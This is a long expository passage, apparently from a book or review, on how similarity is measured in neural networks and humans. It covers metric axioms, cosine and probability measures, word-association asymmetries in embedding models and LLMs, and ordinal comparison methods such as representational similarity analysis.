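To find out how similar two things seem to a person, researchers have to ask or set a task, but they have more options with a neural network. The network represents each item it processes as activations, which are lists of numbers. Researchers can treat each list as a vector, or a point in a space with many dimensions, and calculate how close two points are. They can also measure how likely a language model is to produce one word in response to another, or ask the model to rate similarity on a scale. These methods can give different results for the same items in the same machine. A machine therefore has no single similarity relation, and the choice of measure determines in advance which metric axioms can fail.

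### Four measures and the axioms they obey

Euclidean distances between a network's vectors obey every metric axiom whatever the network has learned, so finding that they are symmetric reveals nothing about the network.

Researchers often prefer the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. One minus the cosine satisfies minimality and symmetry but can break the triangle inequality. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, this dissimilarity is 0.29 between neighbors and 1 between the outer two, and 0.29 + 0.29 is less than 1. As in Yearsley and colleagues' quantum model, the angles themselves obey the inequality, and the violation comes from converting them to dissimilarities. Because the angles obey it, they also limit which cosines can occur together. If a and b have a cosine of 0.9, and so do b and c, then a and c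 must have a cosine of at least 0.62. If the first two cosines are 0.7, the third can be as low as about zero.

The dot product depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as the angle between them. It is symmetric but can violate minimality. The dot product of (1,0) with (3,0) is 3, but with itself it is 1, so by this measure (1,0) is more similar to (3,0) than to itself.

The fourth measure is p(b|a), the probability of producing b given a. It can differ from p(a|b), since "stork" may bring "baby" to mind much more often than the reverse.

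| Measure | Minimality | Symmetry | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | always holds | always holds | always holds |
| One minus the cosine | always holds | always holds | can fail |
| Dot product | can fail | always holds | depends on the conversion to distances |
| Probability of b given a | can fail | can fail | depends on the conversion to distances |

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show that cosines can also be arbitrary, because for some linear models they are not unique. Suppose a model predicts whether a user will like a film from the dot product of a user vector and a film vector. Two films with vectors (1,1) and (1,−1) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first number in every film vector by 3 and dividing the first number in every user vector by 3 raises the films' cosine to 0.8 but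 leaves every prediction unchanged, so the model's behavior can't be used to determine which cosine is correct.

Cosines can also differ systematically from human judgments. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, studied BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. They found that cosine understated the similarity of frequent words to other words and to other uses of the same word, compared with human judgments. They traced this to how often words appear in the training data. A researcher using these cosines could therefore find that common words are less similar to themselves across sentences than rare words are, even though the cosine of any vector with itself is always 1.

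### Word associations as a test

Most early comparisons with human data used free association, in which people see a cue word and write the first word that comes to mind. For their norms, Douglas Nelson and colleagues collected responses to some 5,000 cues from about 6,000 people. The share of people who answer "baby" to "stork" gives p(baby|stork). In *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017) cite an earlier finding that for more than 85% of associated pairs, one direction was at least ten times as likely as the other. This asymmetry is far larger than the one in similarity ratings, but free association is a different task, in which people tend to answer with common words whatever the cue.

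Nematzadeh and colleagues tested word2vec and GloVe, two programs that give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. Since cosines can't be asymmetric, the team converted dot products into probabilities:

p(b|a) = exp(a·b) / [sum of exp(a·w) over every word w]

They then took 7,096 pairs in which each word was a cue for the other, and compared the ratio p(b|a)/p(a|b) in the models and in people. The best correlations were 0.20 for word2vec and 0.48 for GloVe. A topic model, which represents each word by how likely it is to appear in texts on various subjects, reached 0.49 after training on 8 million words, compared with about 6 billion for the best GloVe model.

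The formula for these probabilities limits what the correlations can show. The dot product a·b is the same in both directions, so it cancels out of the ratio of the two probabilities, leaving the sum for b divided by the sum for a. Each sum is a property of one word, like Nosofsky's item biases, so these asymmetries cannot form a cycle. In the topic model, both probabilities come from one joint distribution, and by Bayes' rule their ratio is how common b is relative to a. The models therefore reproduce part of the human asymmetry without any asymmetric relation between two words.

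Jones, Gruenenfelder and Recchia (2011), in *In Defense of Spatial Models of Lexical Semantics*, had already used a similar mechanism to defend spatial models. In one of their word spaces, "baby" was the 22nd most similar word to "stork", but "stork" was only the 9,279th most similar to "baby". They assumed that a word's chance of being the response is its similarity to the cue divided by the total similarity of all the competitors. If the similarity of the two words is 0.4, and the competitors' total similarity is 2 for "stork" and 20 for "baby", the probability of responding "baby" to "stork" is 0.2, and the probability of responding "stork" to "baby" is 0.02. Across 38,740 strongly asymmetric pairs, two of their three spaces predicted the direction about as well as the topic model did, and the third did no better than chance. The frequency of the response word alone also predicted the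 direction about as well as the topic model.

Kaushik and Thompson object that this kind of asymmetry depends on a whole vocabulary of competing words, whereas people can judge one pair at a time. This is a good objection for similarity ratings but a weaker one for free association, where the other words are possible responses.

### Asteroid, belt and buckle

"Asteroid" makes people think of "belt", and "belt" makes them think of "buckle", but "asteroid" rarely makes anyone think of "buckle". Nematzadeh and colleagues found many such triplets in the human data and in the topic model, which can assign "belt" to two topics at once. In word2vec and GloVe, when the first two associations were strong, the third was never close to zero, even after they converted dot products into probabilities. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017) reports a similar difference between people and these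 models for analogies. People judged that nurse is to patient as mother is to baby, and that mother is to baby as frog is to tadpole, but they gave the analogy between nurse–patient and frog–tadpole a lower rating. Across 12 such sets, neither word2vec nor GloVe predicted a significant difference between the three ratings.

Jones and colleagues reply that association data can't test the triangle inequality, because "asteroid" and "buckle" may have some similarity even if nobody answers "asteroid" with "buckle". When they kept only the 80,212 triplets in which people had produced all three associations, stronger first and second associations went with a stronger third (r = 0.42). Their first point is right, but the correlation is weaker evidence, because excluding triplets with a missing association removed the ones that looked like violations.

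### Vectors that change with the sentence

BERT, released in 2018, let researchers repeat these tests with a model that takes context into account. In *Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles?*, Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2020) collected Wikipedia passages that contained both words of a pair, hid one word, and recorded the probability that BERT gave it. They averaged these probabilities to estimate p(b|a), then compared the resulting asymmetries with those in newer association norms covering about 30,000 pairs. They also tested the models against ordinary ratings of how similar or related two words are. The table shows the correlations with human data.

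| Human data | GloVe | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry of associations | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Ratings, MEN word pairs | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Ratings, SimLex-999 word pairs | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Ratings, WordSim-353 word pairs | 0.64 | 0.28 |

BERT-large matches people better than GloVe on asymmetry but much worse on ratings. The measures probably explain some of this. For the ratings, the team used dot products for GloVe but the geometric mean of p(a|b) and p(b|a) for BERT, and there is no reason to expect that mean to behave like a similarity rating. The asymmetry score also has a problem, because the team calculated p(b|a) by dividing by the number of passages that contained a. Part of the asymmetry therefore reflects how common each word is in Wikipedia and would be there whatever BERT had learned.

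Rodriguez and Merlo (2020), in *Word associations and the distance properties of context-aware word embeddings*, used the cosine to test for asymmetry. The cosine of two vectors is the same in either order, but BERT's vector for a word depends on the sentence, so swapping two countries in a sentence can change their cosine. Rodriguez and Merlo put Tversky's 21 pairs of countries into sentences such as "North Korea is similar to China", calculated the cosine between BERT's vectors for the two countries, and repeated this with the countries swapped. The cosine was higher with the prominent country second in 16 of the 21 pairs. If order made no difference, a result at least that lopsided in this direction would occur about 1.3% of the time. With "is roughly" and "is essentially" in place of "is similar to", the counts were 14 and 12, which are compatible with chance.

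Each country gets a new vector in each sentence, so the comparison involves four points, and this result doesn't mean that the distance between two points depends on direction. A country's vector may depend on whether its name comes first or last, and swapping the names changes their positions as well as the direction of comparison. Swapping the names in a neutral sentence such as "North Korea and China are countries" would help to show how much of the effect comes from position.

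The asymmetry also did not extend to pairs of a specific word and a general one, like "dog" and "animal", in the way Tversky's account would suggest. Across 652 such pairs, the average cosine was slightly higher when the general word came first (0.452 against 0.443). Rodriguez and Merlo note that people seem to prefer the opposite order, as in "a dog is essentially an animal".

They also report that BERT violates the triangle inequality much as people do. But they counted a violation whenever the first two cosines were above a threshold and the third was below it, which the inequality often allows. Only 263 of their 12,664 triplets had a third association in the human data, so a threshold high enough to exclude most third pairs would match the human data in most cases. And because BERT gives "belt" one vector beside "asteroid" and another beside "buckle", the three cosines don't describe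 a triangle.

### Asking language models to rate similarity

Chatbots let researchers ask a machine the same question they ask a person. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe studies in which language models' ratings reproduced the color wheel and the structure of musical pitch. GPT-3, for example, rated tones as less similar the farther apart they were, but more similar again at an octave. These studies show that model ratings can have a human-like structure, but fitting a map to the ratings removes any asymmetry, as it does with human ratings.

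Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, tested eight models for asymmetry. They asked each one to rate the similarity of Tversky's 21 pairs of countries from 0 to 20, with the two orders of each pair in separate prompts. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B, three versions of Llama 2 and two of Llama 3. They used three wordings and four settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, for a total of 96 combinations of model, wording and temperature.

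They counted a combination as human-like if ratings were significantly higher with the less prominent country first and the difference disappeared when both orders appeared in the same prompt. They report nine such combinations, though their table lists eight. The effect sizes below are the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps across pairs, calculated from the published t statistics. By the same calculation, the effect in Tversky and Gati's human ratings was 0.64.

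| Model | Wording | Temperature | p | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | how similar are A and B | 1.0 | 0.024 | 0.46 |
| Mistral 7B | how similar are A and B | 1.5 | 0.046 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | how similar are A and B | 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | is A similar to B | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | is A similar to B | 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.49 |
| Llama 2 13B | degree to which A is similar to B | 0.5 | 0.036 | 0.41 |
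| Llama 2 13B | degree to which A is similar to B | 1.5 | 0.034 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4 | degree to which A is similar to B | 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.42 |

Uprety and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B are aligned with people on this task at certain temperatures, but the evidence is weak. With 96 tests and a 5% threshold, about five would be significant even if order never mattered. A standard correction for 96 tests would require a p-value of about 0.0005, and the smallest here is 0.017. If the models had been as consistently asymmetric as Tversky and Gati's participants, most of the 96 combinations should have shown it. So these models' ratings were probably closer to symmetric than people's, though all eight models are now old and newer ones may behave differently.

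The second condition is also a doubtful test of whether a model is human-like. Uprety and colleagues expected people to give identical ratings when they see both orders together, but Aguilar and Medin found a clear asymmetry only when the same people rated both directions one right after the other. GPT-4 and the two Llama 3 models gave identical scores whenever both orders were in one prompt. They may have treated similarity as symmetric, or just repeated the first score.

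Other changes of context can affect a model's ratings. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) describes an experiment in which models rated the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 in three contexts. The ratings reflected a mixture of numerical distance and edit distance, which is the fewest digit changes, additions or removals needed to turn one number into the other. For example, 199 is closer to 999 than to 200 in edit distance, because only its first digit has to change. Edit distance still influenced the ratings when the team wrote the numbers in base 4 and base 8.

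A model that mixed two standards of similarity in fixed proportions would still obey the triangle inequality, because the sum of two distances is also a distance. But the inequality could fail if the model used whichever standard made each pair look more alike. Then 199 would be close to 200 in value and to 999 in its digits, even though 200 and 999 are far from each other. Similarly, Cuba resembles both Jamaica and Russia, which don't resemble each other.

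### Where an asymmetry in the ratings could come from

If a current model rated North Korea as more similar to China than China is to North Korea, the cause could be its representations of the two countries, the text it was trained on, or the position of the names in the prompt.

Position is the easiest to test. Three of the eight combinations in the table used the question "how similar are A and B", which makes neither country the subject. If those asymmetries are real, grammatical roles can't explain them, but the order of the names might. A researcher could also ask, "Compared with China, how similar is North Korea?" This keeps China as the referent but puts it first. An asymmetry that depends on which country is the referent would be closer to what Tversky described than one that depends on which name comes first.

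Training text is harder to rule out. Writers may compare small countries with large ones more often than the reverse, and a model could learn that pattern without representing the countries in any particular way. The training data may also include discussions of Tversky's own examples. How common an answer is can affect whether a model produces it. In an example from Ku and colleagues, GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in text. Ratings are numbers too, so a model that tends to produce common numbers could round away a gap of half a point or turn a tiny difference into a large one.

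Invented countries would help with both problems. A researcher could describe one country in twenty sentences and the other in five, with some shared facts, and counterbalance the order of the descriptions. No training text would compare the two, so an asymmetry would have to come from the information in the prompt or how the question used it. To connect the asymmetry to the model's representations, the researcher could alter the activations for one country and check whether the asymmetry changed as predicted. A correlation between activations and ratings would be weaker evidence, since both could depend on the same wording.

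### Comparing human ratings with activations

Many studies compare human ratings or choices with machine activations. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), for instance, compares similarities calculated from language models' internal representations with human ratings of 999 word pairs and with more than 450,000 human choices of the odd one out. This is a reasonable way to test whether activations contain the information people use. It is a problematic test of whether two systems have the same similarity structure, because it compares two kinds of relation.

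Some of the resulting mismatch is guaranteed because Euclidean distances between activations are the same in both directions. They can't reproduce the two different ratings people give North Korea and China depending on which is compared to which, even if the machine would give the same two ratings when asked. A rank correlation allows for a nonlinear relationship between distance and rating, as long as the order is preserved, but it can't make the distances asymmetric. Averaging the two human ratings removes this mismatch by discarding the asymmetry.

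The choice of measure matters even when the direction of comparison doesn't. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of 90 pairs of responses to questions. Similarity between embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to whole texts, correlated with these ratings at 0.40, while a measure that matched information sentence by sentence reached 0.59. The texts and ratings were the same, so the difference must come from the measures, although both correlations are uncertain with only 90 pairs. *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (2026) reports a larger gap for exam questions. It tested how well similarity between two questions tracked the relationship between test takers' answers to them, after accounting for ability. The correlation was 0.50 for a language model's similarity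 ratings and 0.06 for cosine similarity. This outcome is not a human similarity judgment, but it shows that cosine similarity and a model's ratings may have little in common.

Asking both systems the same question avoids the problem, as when Kawakita and colleagues compared people's color ratings with GPT-4's. The same can be done with free association, since *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* (2024) provides associations generated by language models. But a language model's color ratings may resemble ours because it has learned our descriptions of colors from text. Activations are less open to this objection only if they come from a system that processes the colors themselves.

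A researcher who still wants to use activations can measure how much of the mismatch comes from the method by comparing the machine's activation distances with its own similarity ratings. Suppose a person's ratings and the machine's ratings each correlate at 0.4 with the activation distances. The person's low correlation is then no evidence that the person and the machine differ, because the machine's own ratings match its activation distances no better.

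## Comparing only the order of similarities

The ordinal criterion counts two systems as matching if they rank pairs of items by similarity in the same order. Suppose a person's distances are 2 between red and orange, 6 between orange and blue, and 7 between red and blue. A machine with distances of 3, 50 and 51 for the same pairs would meet the ordinal criterion but fail an isometry test, even after rescaling. The researcher doesn't have to choose a function linking distance to similarity, because Shepard's exponential, the Gaussian and every other strictly decreasing function give the same order.

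The full criterion compares the similarity of any two pairs, such as red–orange and blue–green. A more limited form compares only pairs that share an item, such as red–orange and red–blue. Kleiner and Ludwig's argument that relative similarity is part of experience used three color chips in this way, so it supports the limited form more directly than the full one.

### Rank correlation

With many items, two systems will almost never agree on the whole order. The 93 colors in Kawakita and colleagues' studies form 4,278 pairs, and an exact match would fail if the systems ranked just two almost equally similar pairs in opposite orders. Researchers therefore measure how closely the orders agree, usually by representational similarity analysis. They make a dissimilarity matrix for each system, list the entries for all pairs of distinct items in the same sequence, and correlate the two lists. Nili,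 Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend correlating ranks because a model's dissimilarities may not be linearly related to those measured in a brain.

If the machine's distances were 2 for red–orange, 8 for orange–blue and 7 for red–blue, its ranks would be 1, 3 and 2, against the person's 1, 2 and 3. Spearman's coefficient, the ordinary correlation between the ranks, would be 0.5. Kendall's tau-a is the number of comparisons in the same order minus the number reversed, divided by the total number of comparisons, which gives (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

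The choice of coefficient matters when a model predicts ties. Nili and colleagues used a known model to simulate brain data for 92 images. Two cruder models, which only sorted the images into categories, scored higher than the true model on Spearman's coefficient but lower on Kendall's tau-a. A machine that only distinguished warm colors from cool ones could therefore seem more human by Spearman's coefficient than one that reproduced people's finer distinctions.

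Each item appears in many pairs, so the entries in a matrix aren't independent and the usual significance test for a correlation doesn't apply. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* instead shuffles the item labels 10,000 times to estimate how large a correlation could arise by chance. Nili and colleagues say this test needs at least seven items, because six allow only 720 arrangements, and their software requires 20 items. A significant result may still not extend to other items. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) points out that a test that considers only variation between participants doesn't justify conclusions about new stimuli.

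Rank correlation remains common in comparisons of people and machines. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) uses it to compare model representations of images and captions with brain responses and human judgments. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* prefers Spearman's rank correlation to ordinary correlation on the grounds that it is unaffected by scale. Changing the units doesn't affect ordinary correlation either, but rank correlation is also unaffected by a curved relationship, as long as the curve preserves order.

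Both studies use human data from tasks in which people arrange pictures on a screen, with similar pictures close together. Distances on a flat surface are always symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, so every such arrangement does too. Most analyses of this kind also leave out self-similarity and use only one half of each matrix. A high rank correlation is therefore not evidence that either system obeys minimality or symmetry.

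A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee that individual items match, either. Kawakita and colleagues found this with both the LAB formula and RGB, the red, green and blue values that screens use. Distances in RGB had a fairly high rank correlation with people's color similarities (0.60), but matching the two without labels paired only 5.38% of the colors correctly.

A low correlation can also mislead when the machine's matrix comes from its activations. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show that networks whose representations serve the same function equally well can have different similarity matrices. The geometries themselves differ, so ranking the entries may not remove the difference.

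### Why order alone cannot violate the triangle inequality

Any symmetric ranking of pairs is compatible with the triangle inequality. Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2025), in *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments*, prove this by replacing each dissimilarity u between distinct items with a new distance:

G(u) = 1 + u/(1 + u)

The proof has three steps:

1. As u grows, u/(1 + u) also grows but stays between 0 and 1. The new distances therefore keep the original order and lie between 1 and 2.
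2. A detour through a third item has two legs, each longer than 1, so its total length is more than 2.
3. The direct distance is less than 2, so it is always shorter than the detour.

Dissimilarities of 1, 1 and 10 violate the triangle inequality. The formula changes them to 1.5, 1.5 and about 1.91, which satisfy it. The exact formula doesn't matter, since 1.1, 1.1 and 1.9 would work equally well. Like adding a constant, this repair works by making the distances more alike, but that doesn't affect an ordinal comparison, which uses only their order.

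The triangle inequality is therefore no obstacle to the ordinal criterion. Tversky and Gati could use order as evidence against distance models only because they also assumed that distances add up along a path. Even Euclidean distances can fit any symmetric order if the space has enough dimensions. In n − 1 dimensions, n items can all be equally far apart, as in an equilateral triangle for three items or a regular tetrahedron for four. Moving the items slightly can then produce any order of the pairs. An order can still rule out a map with two or three dimensions.

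### Testing symmetry with three questions

Order can still reveal asymmetry. The simplest way is to rank the two directions of a pair separately. If North Korea's similarity to China ranks above China's similarity to North Korea, no symmetric distance fits. Victor and colleagues devised a test that never compares the two directions of a pair side by side. It uses three questions about items x, y and z:

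- Is x more similar to y or to z?
- Is y more similar to z or to x?
- Is z more similar to x or to y?

Suppose the answers are y, z and x. If the distances were symmetric, each pair would have only one distance. The first answer would then make the x–y distance smaller than the x–z distance, the third would make x–z smaller than y–z, and the second would make y–z smaller than x–y. The x–y distance would have to be smaller than itself, so no symmetric distance can produce these answers.

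Conversely, answers that don't form a circle always fit some symmetric distance. Each question compares two of the three pairs, so these answers put the pairs in order from most to least similar, and a researcher can assign them distances of 1, 2 and 3. Of the eight possible sets of answers, six fit a symmetric distance and two form circles. Because people don't always give the same answer, the test uses whichever answer they give more than half the time. It requires no assumption about how quickly that majority grows as the difference in distance grows.

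A circle could arise if each item drew attention to a different attribute. For example, cards x and y might have the same color, y and z the same shape, and z and x the same size. Someone who judges x by its color, y by its shape and z by its size will say that x is most like y, y is most like z, and z is most like x. Goldstone and colleagues found a different kind of circle, in which the target stayed the same while the options changed.

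### Asymmetries that the three questions miss

The test can't detect asymmetries that come from biases toward single items. In Nosofsky's model, the bias for the first item makes no difference here, because that item is the same for both options in each question. With s for the symmetric similarity and c for the bias of the second item, a circle would require:

- s(x,y) + c(y) > s(x,z) + c(z)
- s(y,z) + c(z) > s(y,x) + c(x)
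- s(z,x) + c(x) > s(z,y) + c(y)

Adding the three lines gives the same total on both sides, because each symmetric similarity and each bias appears once on the left and once on the right. The three inequalities therefore can't all be true. The same cancellation rules out longer circles, and it applies to Tversky's contrast model if the saliences of features are additive. If pure red gets higher ratings than off-red only because it is more prominent, people's answers will pass the test even though their ratings are asymmetric.

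Passing the test on every set of three items doesn't guarantee symmetry among four or more, either. For example, four items could sit at the corners of a square, with opposite corners very dissimilar and each item more similar to the next one around the square than to the previous one. Symmetric distances can't produce this cycle, but any three of the items pass the test, because the two at opposite corners are both more similar to the one between them than to each other.

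### Results for textures, faces and brightness

Victor and colleagues turned the test into a symmetry index. For each set of three items, they estimated the probability that the person's true preferences don't form a circle, and averaged the logarithms. The maximum is 0. Without any data, the index would be log(3/4), or about −0.29, because six of the eight possible sets of answers fit a symmetric distance.

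| Items | People | Task | Judgments per person | Symmetry index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 black-and-white textures | 4 | rank eight textures by similarity to a reference | 28,000 | usually above −0.1 |
| 24 photographs of 12 faces | 2 | rank eight faces by similarity to a reference | 28,000 | usually above −0.1 |
| 16 disks with dark or light surrounds | 3 | choose the disk with the odd brightness out of three | 8,960 | close to 0 |

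An index of −0.1 means that a set of three typically has about a 90% probability of fitting a symmetric distance, compared with 75% before any data. When the team reversed randomly chosen answers, the index fell below its value for the real data. The results for textures and faces are therefore evidence that circles are rare, although they come from only four people, including one of the researchers.

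The brightness result is much weaker evidence because the task couldn't produce a circle. When people chose one of three disks as the odd one out, the team counted each of the other two as more similar to the other than to the odd one. Disk x therefore counts as more similar to y than to z if people chose z as the odd one more often than y. In a circle, x would be more similar to y than to z, z more similar to x than to y, and y more similar to z than to x. People would then have to choose z more often than y, y more often than x, and x more often than z, which is impossible.

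These results are consistent with the asymmetries that Tversky and Rosch reported, which could come from the prominence of individual items. The results also suggest that, when people compare simple visual items, they rarely change their standard of comparison so much that no symmetric order fits their judgments.

### Differences that survive any linking function

The order of similarities can also rule out some shapes of space. Suppose someone finds the pairs red-green and blue-yellow each more dissimilar than any other pair of these four colors. The four colors can't lie on a line. If they did, the most dissimilar pair would be at the ends and the other pair in the middle, but two middle items are always closer to each other than either is to the end farther from it. Changing the linking function can't remove the conflict, because the argument uses only order.

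Victor and colleagues applied a test of this kind to brightness, to check whether the order of similarities fits a line or, more generally, a branching tree in which distances add up along the branches. An index near 0 indicates a good fit; with no data, its value is about −0.41. When all the disks had the same surround, people's judgments were compatible with a single scale from dark to light. When the surrounds differed, the fit varied between people. Across subsets of disks with both surrounds, one person's index ranged from −0.26 to −0.17 and another's from −0.08 to −0.03. This suggests that the two people compared disks across surrounds differently, a difference that changing the linking function couldn't account for.

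### How easily systems match by chance

An exact match in order means very little with only three items. Three items form three pairs, which have only six possible orders. If every order is equally likely, two unrelated systems will agree one time in six. If the researcher hides the labels and accepts any pairing of one system's items with the other's, some pairing will always make the orders match. The researcher can pair the item left out of one system's closest pair with the item left out of the other's, then pair the remaining items so that the other two distances fall in the same order.

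| Items | Pairs | Possible orders | Chance of a match with labels | Chance of a match without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 in 6 | certain |
| 4 | 6 | 720 | 1 in 720 | 1 in 30 |
| 5 | 10 | 3,628,800 | 1 in 3,628,800 | 1 in 30,240 |

The table assumes no ties and that all orders are equally likely, so it understates how often real systems would match for uninteresting reasons. If a person and a light meter both place three grays on a line from dark to light, the darkest and lightest must be the least similar pair. Only two orders are then possible, and the chance of a match with labels rises to one in two. A match is more impressive if it includes comparisons that the items' physical properties don't already determine.

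### When order nearly fixes the distances

Kleindessner and Luxburg (2014), in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding*, proved a conjecture from the 1960s about large finite sets of points in Euclidean space. The order of all the distances between the points approximately determines their arrangement, except that the whole arrangement can be moved, rotated, reflected or rescaled.

An informal argument shows how a researcher can measure distances using only their order, without any numbers. To find the midpoint between two items, the researcher looks at how far every other item is from the farther of the two, and picks the item for which this distance is smallest. If there are items everywhere in the space, the chosen one will be very close to the midpoint. Repeating the procedure gives quarters, eighths and so on, until the researcher can measure any distance in fractions of the distance between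 the original two items.

Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, showed that comparisons between pairs with a shared item are enough to recover the items' arrangement if the number of dimensions stays fixed and the items fill a connected region more and more densely. With comparisons between any two pairs, the error shrinks at least in proportion to the largest gap between the items. Arias-Castro could not prove the same rate for comparisons with a shared item.

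If a person and a machine both meet these conditions and rank all pairs in the same order, an isometry approximately matches their spaces after rescaling. The ordinal criterion is then almost as demanding as the isometry test, but the researcher doesn't need to know the linking function. A person who sees large differences as compressed could still match a machine that doesn't, as long as the same curve compresses every distance. Stark and colleagues found different curves for different lines in color space, which could change the order of similarities.

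The theorem doesn't contradict the proof about the triangle inequality, because order fixes the distances only if the researcher assumes a Euclidean map with a few dimensions. The same densely packed colors could have distances squeezed between 1 and 2, which would keep the order and obey every metric axiom but wouldn't fit such a map. Assuming a Euclidean map means assuming the metric axioms, so the theorem can't be used to defend them against Tversky. The theorem is also of little use for activations in hundreds of dimensions, because no realistic number of items could fill such a space densely.

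### What a finite experiment leaves open

Distances can change a lot without changing their order. If four items lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 3 and 7, the six distances between them are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7. Moving the last item from 7 to 100 changes the three largest distances to 97, 99 and 100 but leaves the order the same. Two systems could therefore match perfectly in order even if only one of them placed the fourth item far from the rest.

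Adding one item in the gap, at 5.5, removes most of this freedom. If the first three items stay where they are, the new item has to be below 6, because it is closer to the item at 3 than that item is to the one at 0. The last item has to be above 6, because it is more than 3 units from the item at 3, and below 8, because it is less than 2 units from the new item.

How much we can learn from the order of similarities therefore depends on where the items are as well as how many there are. A list of animals, tools and vehicles may leave wide gaps between categories, and we may then learn little from the order about how far apart the categories are. Even in a three-dimensional color space without such gaps, halving the spacing between items for more precision takes about eight times as many items. Going from 93 colors to 744 would increase the number of pairs from 4,278 to 276,396.

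Researchers don't need to test every comparison. Arias-Castro showed that comparisons with a few well-chosen reference items can be enough, and that the number of comparisons can grow only slightly faster than the number of items. But his theorems assume that every comparison is correct, whereas people make mistakes and rating scales produce many ties. If 4,278 pairs each receive one rating from 0 to 7, at least 535 must share the same rating. Averaging several ratings breaks some of the ties, though the order of pairs with nearly equal averages may still be noise.

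A fitted map does not remove this uncertainty either. *Lens depth function and k-relative neighborhood graph* (2016) notes that methods for turning comparisons into a map often give results that depend on a random starting arrangement, and it recommends analyzing the comparisons directly. A researcher testing for an ordinal match between a person and a machine would therefore report how often the two agree on comparisons that each answers consistently. A researcher who also wants to draw conclusions about distances should show how far the items could move on the map without changing those answers.

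### When the order itself changes

Using only order removes some effects of context. If a new list raises or lowers every rating without changing the order, the ordinal criterion is unaffected. But an uneven shift, like the one Tversky and Gati found for American and European pairs in mixed lists, can reorder pairs whose ratings were close.

Context can also reverse which of two items people judge more similar to a third. Tversky reported this for Austria, and Medin and colleagues found it for sunrise, sunbeam and sunset. No linking function can undo such a reversal, because every linking function preserves order.

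Averaging over contexts can hide the problem. Victor and colleagues' method assumes that each judgment is independent of its context, but their ranking task showed eight comparison items at a time, chosen at random for each trial. Suppose someone always judges x more similar to the reference than y in half of these contexts, and always judges y more similar in the other half. The combined data would show a tie, even though the person had a clear preference every time. A machine with no preference in any context would produce the same tie and appear to match the person.

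Circular choices, like those of many students in Goldstone and colleagues' experiment, are a more basic problem because they leave no order to compare. A researcher can still compare two systems choice by choice. Both systems must be given the same options in the same setting, and they match fully only if they also reverse their choices in the same settings.

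## Matching structures that keep the direction of comparison

Researchers who collect judgments of a pair in both orders often average them, because popular methods such as multidimensional scaling need a symmetric matrix, as Tsuchiya and colleagues point out. Averaging can hide a difference between two systems. For example, the average is 3 for a person whose dissimilarity is 2 from a to b and 4 from b to a, for a machine that gives 3 in both directions, and for another machine that gives 4 from a to b and 2 from b to a.

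With only two items, the second machine would still match the person perfectly if the researcher paired the person's a with the machine's b. Adding a third item, c, rules this out.

| System | a to b | b to a | a and c, either way | b and c, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Machine 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Machine 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

After averaging, every system has distances of 3, 6 and 8, so both machines pass the isometry test. Because the three distances differ, only one pairing preserves them, and it pairs a with a, b with b and c with c. Under that pairing, neither machine has the person's directed values.

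### The symmetric part and the directional remainder

A researcher can divide any dissimilarity matrix into two parts without losing anything:

symmetric part = [d(a,b) + d(b,a)] / 2

directional remainder = [d(a,b) − d(b,a)] / 2

The person's symmetric part for a and b is 3. The remainder is −1 from a to b and +1 from b to a, and adding these to 3 gives back 2 and 4. From a to b, the remainder is 0 for machine 1 and +1 for machine 2.

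If a researcher measures mismatch as the sum of squared differences between two systems' dissimilarities, the total also divides exactly into a symmetric part and a directional part. For the person and machine 2, the total is 8, all of it directional. Reporting the two parts separately is useful because asymmetries in ratings are usually small, so a good overall score may show only that the symmetric parts agree.

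Machine 2's table is the person's table with every direction reversed, which could result from inconsistent labeling. "From a to b" might mean that a is the subject of the question, or that a appears first. The researcher has to use the same meaning for both systems before comparing remainders.

Directional values can also rule out matches that distances allow. Twelve hues evenly spaced around a circle can be rearranged in 24 ways that preserve every distance, including leaving them all in place. Suppose that each of the other eleven hues is slightly more similar to red than red is to it, and that there are no other asymmetries. Red then has to match red, so only two of the 24 remain: leaving every hue in place, or reflecting the circle about red.

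### Matching every directed value

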